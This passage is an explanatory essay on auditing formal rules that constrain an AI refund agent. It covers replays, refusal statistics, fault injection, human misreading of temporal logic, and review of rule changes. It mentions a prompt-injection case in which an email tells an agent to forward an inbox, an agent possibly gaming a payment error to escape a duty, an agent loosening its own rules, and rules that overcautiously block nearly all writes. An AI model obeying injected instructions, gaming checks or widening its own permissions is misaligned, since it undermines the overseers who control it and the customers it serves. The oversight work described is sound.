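In *On well-separation of GR(1) specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) study specifications that are non-well-separated, meaning the agent can satisfy them by preventing the environment from keeping the assumptions. They distinguish several cases and regard such solutions as valid but usually undesired. The deletion method also works here. The auditor drops assumptions one at a time, as long as the agent can still force a violation, and then rewords those that remain.

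A developer who builds the controller from the rules can also build one that never prevents the environment from satisfying an assumption, even where it could. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) shows how to synthesize such controllers. A language-model agent isn't built this way, so an overseer has to change the rules so that the agent has no way to make an assumption fail.

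### Removing assumptions nobody needs

An auditor can find unnecessary assumptions by dropping each one in turn and checking whether the set stays realizable. *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability and Why Should I Care?* (Shalom and Maoz, 2023) automated this and found that unnecessary assumptions were very common in benchmarks from the literature. Controllers built from specifications with such assumptions are correct but fragile, because they keep their guarantees only in very specific environments. Removing the unnecessary assumptions produced controllers that worked in more environments, and in almost all cases it saved more time than it took. The benchmarks were specifications for synthesis tools, so the results don't show how common unnecessary assumptions are in agent policies. Policies may well accumulate them in a similar way, since people add assumptions to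 solve one problem and seldom check later whether they are still needed.

Dropping an assumption can have effects that the realizability verdict doesn't show. Ehlers and Raman therefore also check whether the assumption lets the agent win from more states or reach a goal with less waiting. The first check matters for delegation because an assumption the agent doesn't need at the start may still help it in the states where repairs begin.

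With the revised R4, the assumption that the supervisor answers within two steps passes neither test, so the overseer can delete it. The agent can keep its rules without the assumption, because it may now decline if the supervisor doesn't answer. The assumption also doesn't help an agent that asks one step late, since the supervisor could still answer after the deadline. The limit of five open questions can stay among the agent's rules as a courtesy to the supervisor, but the agent's duties to customers no longer depend on it.

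The remaining assumption is that card payments go through unless the status service reports an outage. The agent cannot make this assumption false, because it has no influence over the gateway. The assumption is also necessary, since R4 and R5 would clash without it. But the overseer can determine whether it is true only by checking the gateway's past behavior.

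## Replaying recorded runs against the rules

The shop can check the refund agent's remaining assumption by using its payment log to count the card payments that failed while the status service reported no outage. It can also test the rules against records of past conversations, which can reveal a well-formed rule that is wrong about the business, an error a solver can't detect.

NOMOS, which compiles written policies into rules, produced such a rule from a telecom policy. The policy required the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent has a reason to send one. Yu and colleagues report that the rule passed every static check. A solver would probably have passed it too, since some runs satisfy the rule and others violate it. A floor requiring payment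 requests for overdue bills would have caught the mistake, but someone would have had to think of writing it.

### Counting refusals by rule and tool

In a replay, the checker judges recorded tool calls without executing them. The auditor takes these steps:

1. Collect complete runs, ideally from an agent that worked without the rules, because enforcement changes what the agent goes on to do. Mark each run as successful or not, using a test that doesn't depend on the rules.
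2. For each call, restore the facts the checker would have had at that moment.
3. Note whether each rule's trigger occurred and whether the rule would have refused the call. If every rule allows the call, update the facts as the live checker would, for example by using up a supervisor's approval.
4. For every pair of rule and tool, add up the calls, the triggers, the refusals, and the refusals inside successful runs.

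The second step is difficult if a rule needs information that the recorded call doesn't contain. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, had a rule that compared the owner of a ticket with the user cancelling it, but the original tool took only a ticket number. They rewound the run to just before the call and asked the model again with the longer list of arguments. If the rest of the call came out the same, they used the new argument for the check and resumed the run with the original call. If they could not reproduce the call in five more attempts, they recorded the result as "unknown", which happened in 10% of GPT-5's airline runs. An auditor should report such cases separately, because counting them as allowed would make the rules look less strict than they are.

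Yu and colleagues replayed 250 airline, 456 retail and 456 telecom runs from τ²-bench. The replay needed no language model, and each decision took about three microseconds. The table shows some results for calls in successful runs.

| Tool | Calls | Refused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom: `send_payment_request` | 49 | 47 | 95.9% |
| Telecom: `resume_line` | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Airline: `book_reservation` | 6 | 5 | 83.3% |
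| Airline: `update_reservation_flights` | 43 | 31 | 72.1% |
| Retail: `cancel_pending_order` | 38 | 12 | 31.6% |
| Airline: `send_certificate` | 0 | – | No verdict |

Both telecom rows come from the same rule about overdue bills. Its condition is backwards for `send_payment_request`, but for `resume_line` it sensibly stops the agent from reconnecting a customer who still owes money. Deleting the whole rule would remove that protection, so the fix is to detach the rule from `send_payment_request` only. This is why the auditor counts pairs of rules and tools.

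NOMOS flags a rule and tool pair if the rule refuses at least 90% of the tool's calls in successful runs. A test that required 100% could have flagged the payment rule in a small log and then dropped it once the two exceptions appeared. But one faulty rule is weak evidence for choosing 90%. The threshold also missed a known mistake, the airline rule that wrongly blocks cabin changes for basic economy passengers, because that rule refused only 72% of calls to `update_reservation_flights`. One more refusal would have reached the threshold for `book_reservation`, but six calls are too few to conclude much from. It is safer to use the percentages to decide which pairs to check first, and then read their refused calls.

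### Zero violations can mean zero tests

If a rule refuses nothing in a replay, agents may always follow it, or its trigger may never have occurred. Researchers in process mining, which studies how organisations work from their event logs, have dealt with this problem for years. Many write rules in Declare, a language of ready-made templates. Its "response" template is G(a → F b), and each occurrence of a is an *activation* of the rule.

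*Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes two measures, the share of activations that end in a violation and the share that end in fulfilment. Both equal 0 if the log contains no activations, so a violation ratio of 0 doesn't show that anyone has ever kept the rule. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by marking each rule as satisfied, violated or vacuously satisfied in each case. Yu and colleagues similarly reported `send_certificate`, which had no calls in successful runs, as unobserved.

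In *On the relevance of a business constraint to an event log*, Di Ciccio, Maggi and colleagues (2018) describe an example log with 1,000 records of people who ate and then measured their glucose, and one record of somebody who drank water and then measured it. The rules "after eating, measure glucose" and "after drinking water, measure glucose" both hold in every record, although the second rule applies to only one of them. In a real log, their software found 1,272 rules of one complicated type that held throughout only because nothing activated them.

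For a simple template, the activation is easy to identify. For an arbitrary temporal rule, Di Ciccio and colleagues build an automaton that tracks, after each event, whether the run so far satisfies the rule, whether that can still change, and which events the rule permits next. An event activates the rule if it changes any of these. Equivalent formulas therefore always get the same result. The older method, which replaces parts of a formula, can give different results for equivalent formulas. When Di Ciccio and colleagues applied it to two equivalent versions of one Declare rule, no run could count as a witness for one of them.

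Counting activations is harder than detecting them. Suppose a customer passes the identity check and then receives three refunds. Under R1, one check covers the rest of the conversation, so the automaton registers one activation, while a count of refund calls gives three. Di Ciccio and colleagues conclude that no general count works without more information, such as whether two meals in the log belonged to the same person. For an audit, it makes sense to count calls, since each is an occasion to refuse. It also makes sense to match calls by order number, so that activity on one order doesn't count as a test of the rules on another.

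### Rules that block nearly every write

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, published in June 2026, Mondl, Maisel and Brock replayed recorded runs to find out how much of a written policy their generated Cedar rules enforce. The runs came from experiments by Hong and colleagues on MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 tasks in which an agent looks up and updates electronic medical records. Hong and colleagues had created an 88-rule policy for the benchmark with help from language models, and had written checks for 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues translated the policy into Cedar automatically and added rules taken from the code of the hand-written checks.

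Most of the tasks only require reading, so the informative figures are for runs in which the agent tried to write to a record:

| How the agent reached the records | Runs with a write attempt | Runs the Cedar rules blocked |
|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 89 | 89 (100%) |
| One tool for each kind of request | 84 | 79 (94%) |
| The same tools with the 23 hand-written checks | 86 | 85 (99%) |

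Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rates to wider coverage of the policy, and say they measured coverage, not usefulness. But a single rule that forbade all writing would score 100% in every row. None of these tasks was designed to provoke a violation, and the agents completed 59 to 67% of them. Hong and colleagues don't report success separately for runs with a write, so we can't tell in how many of the blocked runs the agent was doing its job correctly.

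The two rules with the most refusals, 416 each, both require the agent to restate who the patient is and get the user's confirmation before writing. Both check the same flag, so one is redundant. Many of these refusals may be harmless, because a live agent could ask for the confirmation and continue.

Another 280 refusals came from a rule that rejects any stated priority for a medical order except "stat" (immediately). A separate rule rejects "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. An agent placing a routine order can therefore satisfy both rules only by leaving the priority out. The written policy doesn't require this. The rule came from the code of the hand-written checks, but it still counts as coverage in a tally of blocked runs.

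A third rule, with 346 refusals, matters especially for delegated repair. Under the policy, the agent must stop after a tool error, report the failure and propose safe next steps. The Cedar version forbids every tool call while the last tool result is an error, so the refund agent couldn't even check the gateway's status after a failed card payment. If only a new tool result can clear the error, the agent could never call a tool again, the same deadlock as in the original R6. The replay avoided this deadlock because the recorded agents had carried on after their errors.

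### The recording continues after a refusal

A replay follows the recorded run even after a call that the rules would have refused. A live agent would receive an error message and could change its plan, so a high refusal rate doesn't predict a low success rate. The airline rules refused five of the six bookings in successful runs, yet the agent's success rate was 48% with the rules enforced and 39% without them. That difference could be due to chance, but the improvement was statistically clear when the measure required success in two, three or four attempts at the same task. Hong and colleagues found that the agent completed more MedAgentBench tasks with their hand-written checks (67%) than without them (59%). They suggest that a refusal with a clear explanation helps the agent find a permitted alternative.

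Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, describe software that records every tool response in a run, then runs the agent again with one response altered. The agent receives the recorded responses as long as it makes the same calls as before. Once it does something different, its calls go to the real tools. They built this to study faulty tools, but an auditor could replace a response with a refusal and see what the agent tries next. The auditor should then use test copies of the tools, because the experiment might otherwise pay out money.

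A run labeled successful can still violate the policy. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, 52 of the 239 successful runs without enforcement contained at least one violation, so a refusal inside a successful run may be correct. Yu and colleagues had a stronger language model review all 109 such refusals in the airline and retail replays, and it classified 57 of the refused calls as permissible. Of these, 48 depended on whether a customer's single "yes" covers several announced changes or only the first. More data cannot settle that question, so the overseer has to decide it and write the answer into the policy. Of the other nine, the transcripts supported the rules in six, and the remaining three were the mistaken refusals of cabin changes.

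### Adding failures to the recordings

Ordinary logs contain few repairs. If the card gateway is down 1% of the time, 1,000 recorded refunds would include about ten attempted during an outage, and perhaps none in which a supervisor had just approved a large payment. Public benchmarks are little help. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) notes that the common ones, including τ-bench, don't control what kind of failure occurs, how long it lasts or which alternatives remain.

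An auditor can create the failures by putting a small program between the agent and a test copy of its tools. The program passes most calls through and returns an error for the chosen ones. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines each fault by its probability, its effect on the tool's response and whether a retry can succeed. The last property largely determines how the agent needs to recover. It can retry after a brief timeout, but during a long outage it must find another method.

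Failures can change an agent's behavior so much that its normal runs are a poor guide to how it acts when something fails. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) injected mostly permanent faults, and the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Their 120-billion-parameter model kept no greater share of its normal score than their 20-billion-parameter model. Mazumder and Lia found that when a tool malfunctioned, agents seldom crashed and more often used the wrong output confidently. The auditor should therefore inject false information as well as errors, such as a status service that reports a working gateway during an outage.

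For the refund agent, the auditor first lets the agent repair its plan in the test copy without enforcing any rules, which shows what repairs it actually attempts. The auditor then replays those runs through the corrected rules. Four versions of a gateway failure exercise different parts of the set:

| Injected failure | What the rules do |
|---|---|
| A card payment of 120 fails, and the status service reports an outage | R5 allows store credit and blocks a bank transfer |
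| The outage starts after the supervisor approves 600 to the card | R2 requires a new approval for store credit, and R4 lets the agent decline if none comes in time |
| A card payment of 120 fails, but the status service reports no outage | R5 blocks store credit and R4 gives no reason to decline, so the agent can only retry the card |
| A card payment of 120 succeeds, but the confirmation is lost and the service then reports an outage | R5 allows store credit, and the customer receives 240 |

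The third failure breaks the assumption about card payments. The fourth shows that the rule set is over-permissive, which none of the earlier tests found. Each payment is within the ceiling for a single call, and their total is below the 500 that the agent may pay without approval. The refund tool rejects calls without an open request, but that check fails if the shop closes a request only when the gateway confirms payment.

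The overseer can prevent the double payment by counting an unconfirmed payment as paid and limiting the total to the amount requested. The agent then can't issue store credit until it knows what happened to the first payment, so R4 needs another reason to decline:

- **R4, additional reason to decline.** The gateway has failed to confirm a card payment, and the other rules allow no payment by another method.

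This also gives the agent a way out of the third failure, unless the payment fails at the last step before the deadline. The payment failure has to come from the gateway itself, or an agent could send a malformed payment and use the resulting error as an excuse to decline. Because both changes affect what the agent owes the customer, the auditor has to run the realizability test again.

The auditor should also repeat the injected failures on the corrected rules. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) generates its faults from fixed seeds, the starting values of a random-number generator, to test competing methods on matching failures. An auditor could compare two versions of R4 the same way. Counts from these runs should go in a separate table from counts for ordinary logs, because the auditor chose how often the gateway fails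 and a combined refusal rate would mostly reflect that choice.

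## Deciding on approval and auditing later changes

After the tests, replays and injected failures, the overseer of the refund agent has a corrected rule set and a list of findings. The overseer must now decide whether the agent may repair its plans under these rules. Experiments suggest that rereading the rules is a poor way to make this decision.

### Approval by reading alone

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. Thirteen of them knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic with time limits and numerical conditions. In each of 30 cases, participants decided whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could follow the rules.

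Participants got 45% of the cases right on average. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that they did would have scored about 50%. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred it.

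Participants usually recognized when rules guaranteed a win, but they usually failed to notice when rules allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An overseer could make the same mistake with the original R5 by picturing a sensible payment in store credit and never thinking of a bank transfer.

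In a follow-up study, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better if they have to work out examples. Each of 55 people judged ten cases, now with only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. One group just read the rules. The other two had to draw three winning runs before they could approve a rule set, or one losing run before they could reject it, and software told one of these groups whether its runs followed the rules. The group that only read the rules got 62% right, while the groups that drew runs got 66% without feedback and 67% with it. These differences were not statistically significant, and drawing took about twice as long.

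People who wrongly approved a rule set that allowed a loss had often drawn runs that did follow the rules, but those runs showed only how following the rules could end well. One participant described a better approach, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to get caught.

People also misread single formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested students and researchers on the kind of temporal logic used for the refund rules. In the main rounds, students mistranslated 23 to 24% of formulas into English, and researchers mistranslated 15%. Both groups did worse when writing formulas from English, where students got 47% wrong and researchers 28%.

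Many participants thought that "p until q" holds even if q never happens, which would lead them to misread ¬refund U verified. Others left out "always" (G). Without G, the formula for R1 restricts only the first step, so an agent that first looked up the order could then pay anyone.

None of these experiments tested overseers on a policy for their own business. An overseer knows the shop much better than the participants knew the game, but what a shop wants from its refund policy is far more complicated than "win the game". Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described temporal logic as easy for people to interpret, and none had tested this on anyone except its own authors. An overseer's signature under a list of formulas is therefore weak evidence that the rules match what the overseer wants.

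### What the overseer should see

Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs next to the rules, and Hurley and colleagues suggest having software generate edge cases. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes researchers' experience writing formulas for dangerous traffic situations with a program that generates examples of what a formula means. The researchers found the program useful even though they had a background in logic. Because this is a report from users rather than an experiment, it remains unproven that such examples help overseers make better decisions.

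The audit has already produced most of the material, including the witness runs.

| What to show | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| For each rule, a run in which it takes effect | R3: a customer asks for 120 back after contesting the charge with her bank, and the agent declines |
| The most surprising repair that the rules permit | The card payment of 600 fails, and the agent announces 600 in store credit before asking the supervisor, who then refuses |
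| Every assumption, in plain words | "If a card payment fails, the status service will be reporting an outage" |
| States from which the agent cannot be sure of keeping the rules | Approval for 600 arrives at the last step, and the card payment then fails without a reported outage |

The second row needs some work because a solver can return any solution, including an uninformative one. The auditor can ask for extremes instead, such as the largest payment allowed without approval or the repair that shares the fewest steps with the original plan. This row matters most because the people in both experiments were already good at imagining runs that go well.

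### From findings to a decision

The overseer can approve the rules, approve them with narrower delegation, return them for revision, or keep approving each step. Under narrower delegation, the agent may repair its plans alone in some cases, and a person decides the others. The table lists an outcome for each kind of finding and shows how these outcomes apply to the revised refund rules.

| Finding | Outcome | In the revised refund rules |
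|---|---|---|
| A rule takes effect only in rare states, or other rules imply it | Approve | R5 allows store credit only in an outage, and R6 implies R1 |
| A rule has no effect in any state that a repair can reach | Return for revision | None, now that R3 reads a field that exists |
| The rules permit something the overseer rejects | Return for revision | The agent may announce a refund before the supervisor approves it |
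| The agent can escape a duty by avoiding its trigger | Return for revision | The agent may never start the identity check |
| The agent cannot keep the rules even from the start | Return for revision | None, provided that the assumption about card payments holds |
| The agent can keep the rules from the start, but not from every state where a repair may begin | Approve with narrower delegation | The agent asks for approval of 600 one step late, or a card payment fails at the last step |
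| The rules rely on an assumption that nobody can monitor | Keep step-by-step approval where it matters | None, because the shop can compare its payment log with the status service |
| Nobody can write a rule for the case that the checker can apply | Keep step-by-step approval for that case | Orders without a card |

Two findings send the refund rules back, and each needs a short addition:

- **R2, addition.** Announce no refund until any approval it needs has arrived.
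- **R4, additional duty.** Start the identity check within two steps of a refund request.

The checker can apply the first addition only if `notify_customer` has arguments for the kind of notice, the amount and the destination. The second addition creates a new obligation, so the auditor has to repeat the realizability test.

If the new version passes, the overseer can approve it with narrower delegation. The checker blocks moves that would take the agent out of the winning region, and a person takes over if the agent ends up outside it anyway. Orders without a card go to an employee before the agent accepts the request. If the agent kept such an order, it would have nowhere to send the money under R5 while the gateway is up, and no reason under R4 to decline.

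Sometimes the overseer can delegate less instead of revising a constraint. The overseer could have kept the original R4 and delegated only refunds of up to 500 on undisputed orders, which would have avoided most of the clashes. But a customer can contest a charge in the middle of a conversation, so a person would still have to take over some cases.

### What to watch after approval

The approval covers only the rules, assumptions, states and tools that the auditor examined. Software should therefore check for departures from them while the agent runs, and the overseer should decide in advance what happens when the software detects one.

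To check the assumption about card payments, the software can compare each failed payment with what the status service reported at that moment. A single mismatch need not stop all delegation, because R4 now lets the agent decline in that situation and a person can take the case. If mismatches become frequent, the overseer should suspend repairs of failed card payments and have the auditor test the rules without the assumption. Only these repairs should be suspended, because stopping all delegation would send every step back to reviewers, who would soon stop reading them.

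The agent can also reach a state that the auditor's model does not contain. Suppose the shop starts selling in a second currency, worth three times as much as the first. R2 still compares the amount with 500, so the agent can now refund without approval three times as much as the overseer intended. No rule or tool has changed, and every check passes. The software can catch this by comparing the values in each case, here the currency, with those in the model, and handing the case to a person when it finds a new one. The auditor then extends the model and tests the rules again.

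A new tool should stay blocked until someone has audited it. AWS's service helps with part of this by generating a schema from the tools' descriptions, checking the rules against it, and hiding from the agent any tool that the rules would always deny. But a description can be false, so *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) treats it as untrusted and also examines what a tool does when it runs. The paper tests eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions with unchanged descriptions. A set of logical rules classified 14 of the 16 correctly (88%), using the descriptions, the tools' calls to the operating system and their effects in mock runs. Adding source code analysis exposed more dangerous behaviour but also blocked more harmless tools.

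Automatic vetting made two errors in such a small test, so it can't replace the audit of a new tool. The malicious versions also show that comparing schemas is not enough, because a tool can change its behaviour while its name, arguments and description stay the same. The shop should record which version of each tool's code the auditor examined, and block the tool if the code changes.

### An extra condition that loosens a rule

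The rules will change too, and the wording of a change can mislead. In an example from AWS, a rule permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 units unless they include a limited-edition product. Somebody then adds a condition, so that the exception applies only if the order includes a limited-edition product *and* exceeds 200 units.

The new version has one more condition and looks stricter. But the condition narrows the exception, so the permission covers more orders. An order for 73 limited-edition units did not qualify before and now does. Writing q for the quantity and L for "includes a limited-edition product", the two versions are

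old: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L

new: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200).

To find what has changed, a solver searches for an order that satisfies the new version of the discount rule but not the old one. Every solution is a limited-edition order of 50 to 200 units. Cedar Analysis reports the discount rule as "more permissive" and an unchanged refund rule in the same policy as "equivalent".

An overseer reviewing a change should see one of these orders as well as the edited text. The experiments on reading rules suggest that many people would misjudge the formula, but a statement such as "This change allows a discount on 73 limited-edition units" is easy to judge.

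For rules about whole conversations, the solver searches for a run that follows the new rules but breaks the old ones. The auditor should make the same comparison when someone adds an assumption, because that can also loosen the rules.

### Narrowing and expanding updates

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use this comparison while an agent is working. A language model writes a policy for the user's task and proposes updates as tool results come in. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, an update from P to P′ is a narrowing when

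A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion otherwise. Progent applies narrowings automatically, while expansions need approval. The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between one approval and the next.

An update is an expansion if it allows even one new call, however many others it removes. If the shop replaced store credit with bank transfers in R5, the number of permitted calls in an outage would stay the same, but the update would still need approval because the transfers are new.

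In one of their examples, the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email. The tasks turn out to require reading other emails and posting a summary to Slack, so the policy must expand to permit both. One of the other emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. If this instruction leads the model to propose a rule that allows the forwarding, the solver marks the update as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

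*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's updates depend on a language model filtering out malicious instructions in tool results. The solver's check largely answers this objection, but only if somebody reviews the expansions. Nobody did in the main experiment, because Shi and colleagues set the approver to accept everything to simulate a careless user. The success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, which shows that the policies were good but doesn't test the approval step. When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

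Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so there is some hope that reviewers would read them, although people in an experiment may be more careful than staff doing routine work. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user who approves an expansion by mistake can undermine the protection.

A narrowing of the refund agent's rules shouldn't take effect automatically. It has to pass the floor and the realizability test first. Progent's rules only allow or block tool calls, so a narrowing can at worst keep the agent from finishing its task. But the refund rules also include R4, which obliges the agent to act, so a narrowing can make the set unrealizable, as tying R3 to a real dispute field did.

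### Learning new rules from mistakes

Progent's policies last for one task. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, describe rules that persist and change as people report wrong decisions. A language model turns each action into a record with fixed fields, and rules then allow or refuse it. After each round of feedback, a second model proposes changes such as adding, splitting or deleting a rule, and ordinary software checks each proposal for two problems:

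- A **conflict** exists if one rule allows and another refuses the same possible action. The software rejects any proposal with a conflict and returns the clashing pair to the model.
- A **regression** is an action that the old rules decided correctly and the new ones do not. The software weighs regressions against the mistakes that the proposal would correct.

A rule that passes still has no effect until enough past cases support it. The software estimates how often the rule is wrong and activates it when the median estimate is at most 5%. With s supporting cases and none against, the median is 1 − 0.5^(1/(s+1)), which is 5.2% after 12 cases and 4.8% after 13, so the thirteenth case activates the rule. A rule with one case against it needs about 32 supporting cases.

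This standard is lenient for rules about money, because with a median of 5%, the true error rate is almost as likely to be above 5% as below it. By the same calculation, being 95% sure that the rate is below 5% would take 58 supporting cases. Nguyen and colleagues add that the estimates may be too favourable, because some of the supporting cases may have inspired the rule.

On a mixture of three agent safety benchmarks, VEPA reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the actions its rules covered, compared with 0.80 for the best competitor. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when actions are wrongly allowed or wrongly refused.) Of the decisions that every method had originally made correctly, 3.8% became wrong under VEPA and 8.5% under that competitor, which keeps its lessons as text for a language model to interpret. In a separate test that counted uncovered actions as errors, switching off the verifier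 lowered F1 by 0.13, while activating every accepted rule at once lowered it by 0.03. The checks clearly improve the rules, but some decisions that were originally correct still became wrong.

The shop can adopt the regression check in a stricter form. The audit has produced cases with known answers, such as the bank transfer to a stranger, the two payments of 450, and the customer who receives 240 because a confirmation got lost. The auditor can save these, along with some ordinary refunds that the rules must allow, and replay them all against every new version of the rules. A version that gets any of them wrong should go back for revision, however many other mistakes it corrects.

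The conflict check would not have found the clash between R3 and R4. VEPA compares rules about single actions and has no temporal rules, so it can't express a deadline. It also uses a fixed set of fields, so it could not learn a rule about currency if its records had no currency field.

### Who may propose a change

Anyone may propose a change to the refund rules, including the agent, which is often the first to encounter a rule that blocks legitimate work. But the agent should not approve its own proposals, because loosening a rule may be the easiest fix when it cannot complete a refund. If a customer or a planted instruction has deceived the agent, the deception can also shape the change it proposes, and the agent would rely on the same mistaken belief when approving it.

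Nguyen and colleagues separate proposing, checking and activating rules, but their system also activates them automatically, even when they allow the agent to do more. This gives whoever supplies the feedback some power over the rules. If the shop treated customers' complaints as reports of wrong decisions, customers who objected to every refusal could gradually teach the system to pay them. The overseer is responsible for the rules, so they should personally approve every change that allows the agent to do more.

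Shi and colleagues also let an organisation put fixed rules above those that a model may change. A lower rule can't permit a call that a higher one explicitly forbids, but if the higher rules don't address a call, the lower ones apply. To stop the agent from overriding the shop's ceiling, the shop has to write it as prohibitions in the higher rules.

Suppose the agent has issued a lot of store credit during outages and customers have complained, so it proposes changing R5 to allow bank transfers to any account saved in the customer's profile. The solver classifies the change as an expansion and returns an example of a newly permitted transfer, which sends 500 without approval to an account that someone added to the profile two minutes earlier. The overseer rejects the proposal.
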